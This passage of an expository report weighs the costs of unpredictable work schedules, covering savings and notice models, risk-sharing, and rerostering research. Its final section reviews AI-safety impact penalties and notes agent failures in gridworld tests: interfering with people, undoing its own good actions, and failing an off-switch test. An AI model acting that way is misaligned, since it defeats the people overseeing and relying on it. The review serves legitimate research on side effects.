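Rent makes both problems worse. Raj Chetty and Adam Szeidl showed in a 2007 paper that moderate swings in income hurt people more when they have commitments, meaning spending that is costly to adjust. Because the rent stays the same, the rest of the budget has to absorb the whole swing.

If $200 of Ana's weekly spending is rent, she has $40 left in a bad week and $360 in a good one. Applying the same formula to the other $200, with γ still 2, gives a premium of 25,600/200 = $128, twice the earlier one. After a large and lasting loss, she would move somewhere cheaper, which would spread the loss over her whole budget again. Commitments like rent therefore add most to the cost of swings that are painful but too small to justify moving.

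Notice helps someone with a commitment only if it comes before the deadline for making or cancelling it. If Ana's lease requires a month's warning, two weeks' notice of a lean season won't help with her rent, but five weeks' notice might save her a month's rent. The value of notice probably rises in jumps, at the deadlines for childcare, courses and leases. A penalty that grows by the same amount for each day of missing notice would not reflect those jumps.

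### A model with both saving and notice

Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and colleagues (2025), in *Counting Hours, Counting Losses*, put saving and notice into one model. In week t, a worker has assets a_t, spends c_t, earns y_t and multiplies whatever she doesn't spend by a return R_t. She tries to

maximize Σ β^(t−1)·√c_t, where next week's assets are R_t(a_t − c_t) + y_t and spending must lie between 0 and a_t.

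The discount factor β makes later weeks count for less, and the last condition rules out borrowing. A worker with a "lookahead" of τ knows her exact income and returns for the next τ weeks, and only the probabilities after that.

Their Algorithm 1 finds her best spending in two stages. It first fills in a table V, which lists the highest average utility she can get from each level of assets in each remaining week if she knows only the probabilities. Then, each week, it plans her spending over the weeks she can see, using the table to value the assets she would have left at the end. She follows the plan for one week, after which she can see one more week ahead and the algorithm recalculates the plan.

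#### How much k weeks of lookahead can be worth

The main theorem compares a worker who can see k weeks ahead with one who cannot see ahead. In some cases with weekly income between 0 and Y, the first worker's total utility is higher by at least some constant times k√Y, however well the second plans.

The proof uses an example in which a job lasts k weeks, the worker starts with nothing, and there is no discounting and no return on savings. She earns Y a week in the first half and xY a week in the second, where x is a random number between 0 and 1. If she knows x from the start, she spends (1 + x)Y/2 every week, which is ideal because square-root utility rewards even spending. If she doesn't, she has to choose her first-half spending before she learns x. Whatever total she chooses will be far from ideal for at least a third of the possible values of x. In those cases she loses a fixed amount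 of utility per week on average, so her total loss grows in proportion to k. A theorem by the computer scientist Andrew Yao implies that randomizing her choice doesn't help.

A loss that grows with k can still be small. In this example, a worker without lookahead does best by spending about 70% of Y each week in the first half of the job. She ends up with about 0.5% less utility than the worker who can see x, which is equivalent to a 1% cut in spending. (With γ = 2 in place of the square root, the equivalent cut would be about 4%.) A 1% cut is small, considering that her income may fall to almost nothing halfway through the job.

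Nokhiz and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the value of lookahead, again without discounting or returns. A worker with no lookahead can copy one who sees k weeks ahead by spending nothing for k weeks, then spending each week what the other worker spent k weeks earlier. She can always afford this because by then she has received all the income that the other worker could only foresee. She misses only the utility of the other worker's last k weeks, so two weeks' notice is worth at most two weeks' utility, however long the job lasts.

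With square-root utility, notice therefore looks like a one-time reserve fund, and a worker who already has k weeks of spending in the bank could get the same benefit from her savings. The copying trick relies on this utility function, under which a week without spending has zero utility. With γ = 2, utility is −1/c and a week without spending is infinitely bad, so the proof fails. It should also fail for Ana, who can't stop eating for two weeks to build up a fund.

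*Consumer Autonomy or Illusion* (Nokhiz and Ruwanpathirana, 2025) restates the lower bound and concludes that a worker with lookahead is "always guaranteed" to have an advantage. But the theorem shows only that lookahead helps in some cases. A worker whose pay never changes, for example, gains nothing from learning it early.

#### Two weeks' notice against compensation

The theorem doesn't show how much notice is worth in typical cases, so Nokhiz and colleagues ran a simulation. They drew workers' incomes from US survey data for 2019, divided the workers into four income groups and followed them through a 26-week job. Shocks raised or lowered weekly income by up to 40%, which is the size of Ana's swings. Workers in the same group had the same income, shocks and returns, and differed only in lookahead.

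Utility rose with lookahead in every group, but each extra week added less. Workers who could see a little more than 13 weeks ahead did about as well as those who could see all 26, and higher earners needed less lookahead to get close to the maximum. When savings steadily lost value, the lowest earners came close to their maximum with only about 10 weeks of lookahead, and the highest earners with about 5.

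Nokhiz and colleagues then tested three interventions, each on 50 simulated workers. The first two gave workers two and five weeks of lookahead. The third gave no lookahead but paid workers twice what they lost whenever a shock cut their income, a rule inspired by San Francisco's predictability pay. All three raised utility, but two weeks of lookahead raised it more than the compensation did, and they conclude that money does not substitute for notice.

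This result would be important for the choice between a constraint and a payment, but the comparison has a serious problem. In a bad week, Ana's pay falls $160 below her $400 average, to $240, and the $320 compensation raises it to $560. In a good week she earns $560 anyway. The compensation therefore removes her income risk and raises her average pay by 40%. It is hard to see how advance notice of her hours could do more for her finances.

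The likely explanation is that lookahead in the simulation shows workers their future return on savings as well as their hours. That return ranges from roughly −10% to +10% *a week*, and every worker starts with $123,840. A bad week for savings can therefore cost more than $12,000, or about 31 weeks of Ana's pay. A worker who sees it coming can spend some of the money first, so two weeks of lookahead is closer to a stock tip than to a posted work schedule. Nokhiz and colleagues mention in a footnote that a model with lookahead over income alone would also be realistic, but they don't examine one.

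On the other hand, the large starting assets may well make the simulation understate what notice of hours is worth to people with almost no savings, because someone with $123,840 in the bank barely notices a $160 loss. The trends held up when Nokhiz and colleagues tried starting assets of about $70,000, but that is still more than three years of Ana's pay. They also call their discount factor of 0.95 a commonly used value, but economists normally apply it to a year and the simulation applies it to a week, so a worker values week 26 only about 28% as much as week 1.

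The simulated workers are also ideal savers who solve a difficult planning problem every week. Nokhiz and colleagues defend this as a way to study limits, since even perfect planners lose something when they can't see ahead. That defense is reasonable for testing whether late notice has a financial cost, but not for estimating its size, because real workers might plan worse without notice or make poorer use of it when they get it. The model also can't show whether two weeks' notice is better for a worker like Ana than a given amount of extra pay until someone runs it with lookahead over hours only.

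### Who should carry the risk

Ana's $64 is the cost of uneven pay. The shop could remove it without changing her schedule by paying her the same amount every week, whether it needs her for 15 hours or 35.

Martin Baily and Costas Azariadis developed this idea in the mid-1970s as the theory of implicit contracts. A company's owners can spread their wealth over many investments, so a swing in one wage bill hardly affects them, but workers get most of their income from one job. Both sides therefore gain if the employer offers a steady wage slightly below the average of the fluctuating one, as unwritten insurance. With γ = 2, any steady wage between $336 and $400 would leave both Ana and the shop better off than Schedule C does, if the swings themselves cost the owners nothing.

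They usually cost the owners something. For small risks, the combined premium is lowest when people share a swing in proportion to their risk tolerance, which here is income divided by γ. Suppose the shop's owner lives on $2,000 a week and has the same γ as Ana. The owner is then five times as risk-tolerant as Ana and should carry five-sixths of the $160 swing. Ana's pay would move up and down by about $27 and the owner's income by about $133, or about 7% for each. The combined premium would fall from $64 a week to about $11.

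The answer changes if the shop has ten employees like Ana whose slow weeks all coincide. The total swing is then $1,600, and an owner with $2,000 a week can't absorb most of it. The same rule gives the owner a swing of $533 and each worker a swing of $107, which is 27% of each person's income. A national chain whose stores have their slow weeks at different times could absorb nearly all of the swing. So efficiency is a decent argument for asking more of large employers than of small ones.

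The JPMorganChase Institute notes that much employer-driven instability may be unavoidable, and gives the example of a caterer with unusually few orders for the coming month. The caterer can't create orders, but whether the business or its staff should bear the lost income is still an open question. A caterer with reserves or a credit line could keep paying its staff, while one close to bankruptcy could not.

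Who should bear the risk depends on who can control it, as well as who can tolerate it. Where the shop causes its own swings, for example through badly timed deliveries, bearing the cost would give it a reason to stop. For the same reason, a sensible guarantee would cover only the hours that the shop cuts, not those that Ana chooses to give up. If she could turn down shifts and still collect $400, the shop would soon withdraw the offer.

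Guaranteed pay can also lead to layoffs, since an employer that can't cut hours in a slump may cut staff instead. Some workers might accept that risk in exchange for steady pay. *Consumption, Commitments and Preferences for Risk* shows that people with commitments such as housing may prefer to avoid wage risk even if they face some risk of unemployment, so long as the unemployment risk is concentrated in as few situations as possible. Someone with a lease can move after a rare, severe loss of income, but moving isn't a reasonable response to each week of low pay.

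If this insurance benefits both sides, it is odd that hourly workers don't already have it. Ganong and colleagues found that hourly workers' pay is much less stable than salaried workers' pay, although economists who study pay have often treated hourly workers as bearing the least risk because bonuses and commissions go mainly to salaried staff. Ana may lack this insurance because she couldn't enforce an unwritten promise of steady pay, or because she has so few other offers that the shop doesn't need to make one. Ganong and colleagues think that employers in countries with stricter rules probably absorb more of the risk. They mention working time accounts, which keep pay level while an employer varies hours from week to week and settles the difference later.

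Even with a steady $400 a week under Schedule C, Ana would still learn her hours the night before and have to find a babysitter on short notice. If the shop already insures her pay, λ should reflect only these planning costs. Also including the $64 would charge the shop for a risk that Ana no longer bears.

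## Operations research on keeping schedules stable

For decades, specialists in operations research, the applied mathematics of scheduling and similar decisions, have studied penalties for changing a plan. They first wanted to protect factories from disruption caused by their own planning software, and only later considered the workers being scheduled. Their experiments give a fair idea of what stability costs an organization, but much less evidence of what it is worth to workers.

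### Nervous factories

Material requirements planning (MRP) software works backward from the products a factory expects to sell to determine which parts the factory must make or order, and when. It recalculates these dates whenever new information comes in. Planners call the resulting trouble schedule nervousness, which D. C. Steele wrote about in 1975. Smith and Shulenburger, in *Simulation program to study MRP nervousness*, describe it as small scheduling updates that lead to very large changes in the schedule for finished products.

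Nervousness can arise even when existing forecasts don't change. Suppose a factory expects to need 60, 60 and 50 units of a part over the next three weeks. Each production run costs $100 to set up, and each unit made early costs $1 a week to store. The cheapest plan has runs in weeks 1 and 2 and stores 50 units for a week, for a total of $250. Then the first forecast for week 4 arrives, for 60 units. Now the cheapest plan has runs in weeks 1 and 3, for $320. The forecasts for the first three weeks haven't changed, but anyone who prepared for a run in week 2 has wasted the effort. Keeping that run and adding one in week 4 would cost $350, so the factory saves $30 by moving the week 2 run to week 3.

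One remedy, which Kazan et al. (2000) attribute to Carlson and colleagues, is to add a "schedule change cost" for scheduling a new setup. In the example, any such cost above $30 keeps the week-2 run in place. The problem with this added cost has the same structure as the ordinary one, so the standard algorithm still solves it. In 1984, *A Lot-Sizing Algorithm for Reducing Nervousness in MRP Systems* extended the approach to setups that a new plan cancels. A shop might also want to set separate costs for added and canceled shifts, because Ana has to pay a babysitter when a shift is added and loses pay when one is canceled.

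*A Comparison of Strategies to Dampen Nervousness in MRP Systems* (1986) compared change costs with four other remedies, including safety stock and a frozen schedule. It excluded uncertain demand and examined only changes caused by how the software sizes batches and plans ahead. Those changes are the easiest to justify removing because no customer asked for them.

A frozen period is a part of the schedule that the program may not change. In the simulations in *Freezing the Master Production Schedule Under Rolling Planning Horizons* (1987), freezing up to half of the planning horizon had only a marginal effect on production and inventory costs. This is encouraging for anyone who wants a two-week freeze on a four-week roster, but it may not hold for a shop, because a factory can draw on stock to keep to a frozen schedule and a shop can't store labor.

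### A price for each change

The standard form of the penalty takes the published schedule as its baseline:

minimize C(x) + λ·Σ wᵢdᵢ(x), subject to x ∈ S.

Here x is the revised roster and C(x) is its cost. dᵢ is 1 if assignment i differs from the published roster and 0 if it doesn't. The weight wᵢ lets some changes count more than others.

Suppose demand jumps after Ana's shop has posted its roster, and the program finds three ways to repair it. With every weight set to 1, the totals are:

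| Repair | Cost | Shifts changed | Total at λ = $5 | Total at λ = $15 | Total at λ = $30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $900 | 8 | $940 | $1,020 | $1,140 |
| 2 | $940 | 3 | $955 | $985 | $1,030 |
| 3 | $1,020 | 0 | $1,020 | $1,020 | $1,020 |

Repair 2 costs $40 more than repair 1 and avoids five changes, so it becomes the better choice once λ exceeds $8 per change. Repair 3 costs $80 more than repair 2 and avoids the last three changes, so it becomes the best choice once λ exceeds about $26.67.

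A hard freeze forces the shop to use repair 3, however much or little each change costs a worker. If each change costs a worker $10, the shop spends $80 to spare its staff $30 of trouble. If each costs $50, the same $80 spares them $150. The greater danger is that repair 3 may be impossible because nobody already on the roster can cover the extra demand. With a penalty, the shop would then use repair 2, while a freeze would leave customers unserved.

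Penalties can also miss some compromises between cost and stability. Suppose a fourth repair costs $980 and changes two shifts. It beats repair 2 only when λ is above $40 and beats repair 3 only when λ is below $20, so no value of λ selects it, although a cap of two changes would. A manager who wants to consider such compromises needs a list of good rosters, not just the best one for a single λ.

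The weights can also reverse the result. Perhaps the eight changes in repair 1 are all three weeks away, while the three in repair 2 are all for tomorrow. If a designer counts a change for tomorrow as five ordinary ones, repair 2 scores 15 changes against 8 for repair 1, which makes it worse on both cost and stability.

### Repairing nurses' rosters

When a nurse calls in sick and the ward has no reserve staff, someone has to rebuild the roster. Margarida Moz and Margarida Pato first formally defined this problem in *An integer multicommodity flow model applied to the rerostering of nurse schedules*, using real cases from a state hospital in Lisbon. In *Solving the problem of rerostering nurse schedules with hard constraints* (2004), they added that the repair must avoid major changes to nurses' existing schedules.

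Wickert, Smet and Vanden Berghe (2018), in *The nurse rerostering problem*, give a reason for keeping schedules stable, which is that unpredictable changes disrupt workers' childcare, classes and other responsibilities. Their program counts one change for each day on which a nurse's shift differs from the original. If her Monday shift moves from late to early, her Tuesday off becomes a late shift and her Wednesday night shift stays the same, that makes two changes. Each change adds 100 penalty points. Breaking an ordinary soft rule adds between 10 and 30, so one change adds as many points as assigning ten shifts that nurses had asked not to work.

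Wickert and colleagues ran this on 120 artificial cases with 35, 70 or 110 nurses and rosters of four or eight weeks. Half had scattered one-day absences and half had longer ones. They then froze every day except those on which someone was absent. Averaged within each group of similar cases, the best achievable score got worse by less than 0.6%. On the largest cases with scattered absences, the solver also reached its best roster in about 6 seconds instead of 79. (The score mixes changes with broken rules and includes no money, so this is not the same as a 0.6% rise in labor costs.)

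The freeze did worse on 68 cases from Lisbon, where every rule was a hard constraint. It left eight without a valid roster, though one of those had no solution under any method. For the other seven, about a tenth of the total, every valid repair changed days when nobody was absent. In those cases, a hospital that insisted on the freeze would have to break a labor rule, find outside help or run a shift short.

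Wickert and colleagues also tried the opposite extreme, in which the exact solver minimized disruption and ignored the ordinary soft rules. With 110 nurses, eight weeks and scattered absences, the disruption penalty fell by 16%, but violations of the ordinary rules rose by 48%. Most of the added violations did little to reduce disruption. A simpler search method, which improves the existing roster in small steps, came within about 2% of the same disruption score while ordinary violations rose by only 8%. The exact solver did not protect weekends off or rest days because they were missing from its objective.

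Pato and Moz (2006), in *Solving a Bi-objective Nurse Rerostering Problem*, measured one such conflict in 31 cases from a Lisbon surgical unit with 19 nurses and a 28-day roster. The two objectives were to minimize the number of changes and the workload imbalance, meaning the gap between the shifts nurses were assigned and the shifts they should work under their contracts. Rather than choose a λ, their program searched for a set of rosters in which none beat another on both objectives, and the head nurse would pick one. Such a set can include compromises that a penalty would miss.

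On average, the roster with the fewest changes had 12.1 changes and an imbalance of 3.5 shifts, while the best-balanced roster had 15.8 changes and an imbalance of 1.8. Removing one shift of imbalance therefore took about two extra changes. In five of the 31 cases, the program found no conflict between the two goals. In one of the harder cases, eliminating an imbalance of three shifts raised the number of changes from 9 to about 17. Nurses have an interest in both goals, since a roster that preserves everyone's plans may leave someone short of hours.

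Keeping the schedule completely unchanged was rarely possible in these cases. Even when balance was ignored, the minimum number of changes averaged 11.6 and reached 34 in the worst case.

### Building slack in advance

An organization can also avoid changes by building in spare capacity. In two of Wickert and colleagues' cases, the roster needed no repair because the absences happened to fall on days with more nurses than the minimum. A cheaper option is the reserve shift, during which an employee stays on call and works only if someone is absent.

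Whether slack is worthwhile depends on how often shocks occur. Suppose an ordinary week costs Ana's shop $800, and a week with a shock costs $940 and requires three changes, as in repair 2. The shop could keep reserves for $30 a week, which would bring the total cost of a shock week to $930 with no changes. Reserves add $30 in every ordinary week and save $10 + 3λ in every shock week. At λ = $10 they pay off if shocks occur in more than 43% of weeks, and at λ = $20 in more than 30%. A freeze and a penalty both act after the shock, so neither adds costs in ordinary weeks.

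Forecasts could cut the cost of reserves by placing them on the right days. In *Robust personnel rostering*, Doneda, Smet and colleagues (2024) asked how accurate the forecasts would have to be. They modeled a ward of 35 nurses over four weeks, in which each nurse had a 2.64% chance of being absent on any given day. Instead of training a forecasting model, they simulated forecasts at 121 levels of accuracy, varying both the share of real absences predicted and the rate of false alarms. The program scheduled one reserve shift for each predicted absence. The researchers then generated 100 sets of absences and repaired the rosters.

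Their repair objective expresses the change penalty in wages. Moving a nurse to a different shift costs one day of her pay, and calling her in from a day off costs a day and a half. A reserve shift costs a tenth of a day's pay, and activating it costs another tenth. A shift that only an outside worker can cover costs five times the highest daily wage. The same total includes wages, overtime and outside cover, so a roster with few changes is best only if its reserves don't cost too much.

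When all nurses could replace each other, even a fairly weak absence forecast beat a policy of keeping one nurse on reserve every day. Policies of two or three reserves a day were harder to beat. False alarms were useful because a nurse on reserve for an absence that never happened could cover one that the forecast had missed. Many false alarms could even make up for a forecast that caught few real absences.

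Forecasts helped much less on a second ward, where staff had different qualifications. Even a perfect forecast of the number of absences did no better than a fixed policy of four reserves a day. The program gave reserve shifts to the cheapest available staff, trainees and caretakers, who could not stand in for nurses. The forecast needed to include who would be absent, or at least which kind of worker.

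These results depend on reserve shifts having a low cost, which Doneda and colleagues assumed. They also cite evidence that being on call harms people whether or not they are called in. If Ana is on reserve on Saturday with an even chance of being called, she can't plan her day, but the program records either no change or the mildest kind. If a designer penalizes changes and assigns almost no cost to reserve shifts, the program can improve its score by assigning more of them. People on reserve then have something close to Schedule C, even though the ward's roster is stable.

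Schedulers can build in slack without putting anyone on call. Akkan et al. (2022) look for good university timetables that administrators can later repair with few changes. A shop could do something similar by spreading its experienced staff across the week, so that one absence on Saturday doesn't force it to rearrange Friday.

### Choosing when to tell people

The timing of messages can also cause schedule changes. *Notification Timing for On-Demand Personnel Scheduling* studies a platform run by Merinio, which manages about 15,000 workers. The platform offers open shifts to the most senior workers first. They don't have to answer right away, and for the first few hours a senior worker may take a shift that a junior one has already accepted. The junior worker is then "bumped" and has to choose again, which may bump someone else.

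If the platform contacts everyone at once, slow senior workers displace many quick junior ones. If it contacts people too slowly, some shifts stay empty. The simulation had 150 workers, 50 shifts and six hours to fill them, with response times drawn from 23,204 real records. In these results, senior workers could bump others for two hours after hearing about the shifts:

| Notification policy | Average bumps | Average unfilled shifts |
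|---|---|---|
| Everyone at once | 618.9 | 0 |
| Fixed intervals, after tuning | 83.1 | 0.026 |
| Timetable learned from past cases | 69.4 | 0.07 |
| Stochastic optimization model | 58.3 | 0.17 |
| Perfect knowledge of response times | 0.8 | 0 |

Each successive policy in the table avoids fewer bumps per extra unfilled shift: more than 20,000 from the first policy to the second, about 310 from the second to the third, and about 110 from the third to the fourth. The objective weights an unfilled shift 200 times as heavily as a bump, so the third policy scores best. The fourth also exceeds the average of 0.15 unfilled shifts that management was willing to accept.

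The conflict between filling shifts and not bumping people comes almost entirely from not knowing how quickly people will answer. With perfect knowledge of these response times, the program could fill every shift and bump fewer than one person on average. Response times may be partly predictable, since about half of the workers never respond and a fifth respond within five minutes.

The bump totals are a worst case because they assume that all workers rank the shifts in the same order. When the simulation gave workers somewhat different rankings, bumps fell to 225 under the first policy and 27 under the third. With random rankings, the third policy caused about four bumps. The paper states that the figure of 200 serves to prioritize filling shifts and does not represent the real cost of leaving one empty.

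Reducing bumps can also mean giving some workers less notice. The perfect-knowledge solutions contact slow responders so late that they can't answer before the deadline, and so can't bump anyone. The number of bumps would fall, but a worker who needs two hours to arrange childcare would lose her chance at a shift.

### What a count of changes leaves out

These experiments show how many schedule changes a program can avoid at a given cost, but none measured how a change affected the person whose shift moved. The weights on those changes are assumptions. Without separately measuring how much people value predictability, nobody can tell whether the right λ for Ana's shop is $5 or $30.

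Wickert and colleagues give the same 100-point penalty to a change tomorrow as to one in seven weeks, and the same to moving a shift as to taking away a day off. A designer could easily fix both with different weights. Accounting for differences between nurses would be harder, because the same late shift may suit one nurse and leave another without childcare.

The total number of changes also doesn't show how they are distributed among people. Pato and Moz observed that their rosters had more violations for some nurses than for others. One change each for eight people is probably a nuisance, but eight changes to one person's month could make her lose a second job. Pato and Moz suggest analyzing the objectives separately for different types of nurse, and note that squared penalties give more weight to large violations. Squaring each person's number of changes and adding the results would give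 8 if eight people had one change each, and 64 if one person had all eight.

It also matters whom the penalty is for. The early models charged for changes because a new production run disrupted the factory. Some recent hospital software discourages changes for similar reasons. *The ASP-based Nurse Scheduling System at the University of Yamanashi Hospital* (2025) describes a program that keeps as much of the existing roster as possible, because reviewing a schedule is a burden and large changes may require confirmation from nurses. The paper warns that someone must carefully tune the weight on changes against the other goals. A head nurse who tuned that weight to save herself checking and phone calls might protect her staff well, but only by coincidence.

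### Would employers add the term?

The Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a think tank in Brussels, argues that the fault lies in what scheduling software optimizes and not in optimization itself. CEPS's *Algorithmic management isn't the problem* (2025) cites a survey in which one in four EU workers had their schedules allocated automatically. It argues that:

1. Most of these systems encode the employer's requirements, such as coverage rules, predicted demand and cost ceilings.
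2. Nothing technical prevents worker-centered terms, such as weekly hour bands or minimum rest periods, from joining them in the objective.
3. Existing systems in healthcare, education and business already include goals like schedule stability.
4. So regulators should target harmful design choices and give workers a say in the design.

The rerostering studies strongly support the second and third premises. A penalty for changing the schedule adds one sum to the objective function, and ordinary solvers can solve the resulting problem for a hundred nurses in seconds or minutes.

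Employers have some reason to add the term, because schedule changes cost them something too. According to the notification study, frequent bumps can drive junior workers off the platform. The Yamanashi system also saves its users checking. But employers buy the software and pay for repair 2, while their staff get most of the benefit. An employer that thinks only of its own costs will therefore set λ lower than one that also counts its workers' losses. Suppose each change costs Ana's shop $5 in phone calls and resignations and costs the worker $15. The shop picks repair 1, which costs it $940. When both sides' losses are counted, at $20 a change, repair 2 is cheaper, at $1,000 against $1,060 for repair 1.

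Automation might even lower the employer's λ. Kobayashi, Matsumura and Moriguchi (2026), in *Development and operational deployment of a staff rostering system using mathematical optimisation*, describe software that a Japanese water utility put into use in May 2026. They estimate that preparing a monthly roster now takes 2 to 3 hours instead of 12 to 18. The soft goals they list are to distribute branch-office duty evenly, leave longer gaps between those duties and have two managers present. None of these goals limits changes to a published roster. That may be harmless for 14 staff on fixed daytime hours. In a shop with fluctuating demand, though, the labor of redoing a roster by hand is itself a penalty on changing it. Software removes that penalty, and nothing replaces it unless someone adds an explicit one.

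CEPS seems to accept that employers won't do this unprompted. It wants worker representatives, advised by technical experts, to help decide how worker-centered goals weigh against cost, and it wants employers and developers to have explicit obligations on job quality. It points to a 2021 German law that lets works councils, the elected bodies that represent employees, bring in outside expertise on AI. A law can also raise the employer's λ by setting a price on late changes, as fair workweek laws do with predictability pay. If the shop must pay the worker $15 for each change, its own cost per change rises to $20, and repair 2 becomes the cheapest choice for the shop as well.

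## Impact penalties in AI alignment, in theory and in simulation

An employer that sets its scheduling software to penalize late changes already knows that they are a problem. AI safety researchers have worked on the harder case of an agent that should avoid damage its designer never thought to list. They usually add an impact penalty, a term in the objective that lowers the agent's score for side effects in general. If such a penalty also protected people's plans, the designer of a scheduling program wouldn't have to know about babysitters or evening classes. Most of the penalties that researchers have tested would not protect plans, and some would favor giving less notice.

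### The side-effects problem

Amodei and colleagues described a robot that is rewarded only for moving a box across a room, and so will probably knock over a vase in its path. A designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but can't list everything else the robot might damage, such as walls and electrical sockets. A general penalty for changing the environment looked promising partly because side effects are similar across tasks. For example, a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture. Side effects are also more likely to be bad than good, because people have usually arranged their surroundings to suit themselves.

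The simplest impact penalty measures the distance between the present state of the world and its state when the agent started. The agent then gains by resisting every change, including changes that people make. A scheduling program that measured its impact against January's roster would have a reason to block Ben's move to mornings in June. Amodei and colleagues therefore suggested comparing the world with how it would have turned out if the agent had been passive.

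Most later proposals fit a formula from Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*:

R(sₜ) = R_spec(sₜ) − λ·d(sₜ, bₜ).

R_spec is the reward the designer wrote down, sₜ is the state of the world at time t, bₜ is the baseline state, and d measures how far apart the two states are. Penalties for changing a published roster have the same form, with the roster as the baseline and the number of changed shifts as d.

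### Penalizing lost options

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, built d from what the agent can still bring about. The reachability of state y from state x is

R(x; y) = max E[γᴺ],

where N is the number of steps from x to y, γ is a discount factor, and the maximum is over everything the agent could do. It is 1 if the agent is already at y and 0 if it can never get there.

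One could penalize the agent for making the baseline state hard to reach. But this treats breaking one vase and breaking a hundred as equally bad, since either makes the original room unreachable. Relative reachability instead averages the loss over all states:

d(sₜ; bₜ) = (1/|S|)·Σₛ max(R(bₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0).

The researchers compared the two penalties in gridworlds, which are small simulated boards where a robot moves one square at a time. In one, a box blocks the way to the goal. Pushing it down is quicker but traps it in a corner permanently, while pushing it right leaves it movable. The robot can't restore the starting position after either push, so the cruder penalty gave it no reason to avoid the corner. Relative reachability made it push right, because trapping the box in the corner makes many more states unreachable.

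Attainable utility preservation (AUP), from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaces states with goals. The designer gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals that it isn't supposed to pursue. If Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward it could still earn on goal i after taking action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing, then

Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

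The agent maximizes R(s, a) − λ·Penalty(s, a)/Scale(s), where Scale(s) is the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅). The auxiliary goals can be random, and five were enough in the tests. Breaking a vase interferes with every goal that involves vases, so an agent that protects many arbitrary goals will probably also protect the ones its designer forgot.

Turner and colleagues tested several variants of impact penalties in five gridworlds. In one, a robot had to reach its goal without wedging a crate in a corner. In the other four, it had to avoid bumping into a person, let an off switch work, avoid putting a rescued vase back in danger, and avoid stopping a pallet on its way to someone, respectively.

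| Penalty | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| AUP, starting state as baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, world without the agent as baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP, penalizing only decreases | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
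| Full AUP | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |

The table is better evidence about design choices than about which measure is best. Turner and colleagues expected that relative reachability would also pass all five tests if it used full AUP's baseline and penalized increases as well as decreases.

Both measures count only what the *agent* can do, so they are nearly useless to Ana. If a program moves her shift the night before and can move it back next week, it can still reach almost every roster, so the penalty is small. A binding promise of her hours three weeks ahead puts many rosters out of reach, and relative reachability would penalize the program for making that promise, when measured against doing nothing. Under Schedule C, the shop keeps a free option on 20 hours of Ana's week, and an agent that preserves its own options has the same reason as the shop to prefer that schedule.

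### What to compare the world with

The failures in the last two columns of the table come from the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues call one of them interference and illustrate it with a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant, where a dish is moving toward a hungry person. Eating the dish is irreversible, so when the baseline is the starting state, a robot that is only passing through takes the dish off the belt to stop the person from eating it.

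The inaction baseline is the world as it would have been if the agent had never acted. Using it removes this incentive, because the person would have eaten the sushi anyway, but creates another, called offsetting. Suppose a robot earns a reward for lifting a vase off a belt that would have carried it to destruction. The vase would have broken without the robot, so after collecting its reward, the robot puts the vase back on the belt to match the baseline.

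The stepwise inaction baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The robot is then penalized once for moving the vase and gains nothing by returning it. With this baseline, relative reachability and AUP avoided both interference and offsetting.

Some offsetting is useful, however. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent incurs the stepwise penalty for the vase when it opens the door. After that, a broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door.

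A scheduling program could fail in the same way. Suppose that on Monday it mistakenly posts a 35-hour week for Ana, who will work only 15 hours, and that she will pay a babysitter on Wednesday as a result. The stepwise penalty counts the loss the program can predict on Monday. By Tuesday that loss will happen by default, so sending Ana a correction doesn't reduce the program's penalty.

Lindner and colleagues add that doing nothing isn't always safe, for example when an agent is driving a car on a highway. Doing nothing isn't a sensible default for a scheduler either, because without a roster the shop has no staff and Ana has no pay.

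#### Expectations as a baseline

Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, review three baselines: the initial state, the world in which the agent never acted, and the world in which it stops acting now. None of them depends on what anyone expects. For scheduling, a natural alternative is to compare Ana's hours H with the best forecast she could make from her information I on the day she had to plan:

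d = (H − E[H | I])².

This penalty averages Var(H | I), the variance that Ana can't forecast, so it applies to Schedule C but not to Schedule B.

This baseline handles Monday's mistake sensibly. If the program corrects it on Tuesday, before Ana has to plan, her forecast is right and there is no penalty. A correction on Thursday comes too late to reduce the penalty. The baseline also gives the program no reason to undo old changes. Naiff and Goel warn that reversing something done long ago may cause severe harm, because people may have made decisions based on it. Those people's forecasts will also have adjusted, so an expectation baseline penalizes the reversal.

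Interference becomes rarer but doesn't disappear. If Ben announces in April that he'll move to mornings in June, everyone updates their forecasts, so the program has no reason to block him. But if he quits without warning, his colleagues' hours will change unexpectedly, and a program penalized for every surprise would benefit from making it harder to quit. A designer could penalize it only for surprises that its own decisions caused, but to identify those, the designer must again ask what would have happened otherwise.

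A proposal that Lindner and colleagues take from Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein may be part of an answer. It compares the probabilities of outcomes with and without the agent's actions, instead of comparing the actual world with one imagined history. Noise that the agent didn't cause, such as a rainy Saturday, then mostly cancels out. Lindner and colleagues knew of no working version in 2021.

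### Rewarding the ability to do later tasks

The 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues starts from the idea that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else afterwards. A robot that breaks a vase can't later put flowers in it. Alongside its ordinary reward, the agent receives

r_aux(s) = β·D(s)·Σᵢ F(i)·E[γ^Nᵢ(s)].

Here Nᵢ(s) is the number of steps the agent would need to reach goal state i from s, F(i) is the probability that i is the next task, and β is the weight on future tasks. D(s) is 1 when the current task is over and 1 − γ before that.

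This reward also encourages interference, since a robot that may one day have to handle the sushi has a reason to save it from being eaten. The paper's formal test for this problem removes the reward for the current task. If the agent can then earn more reward than it would by following the default course of action, the extra reward encourages interference.

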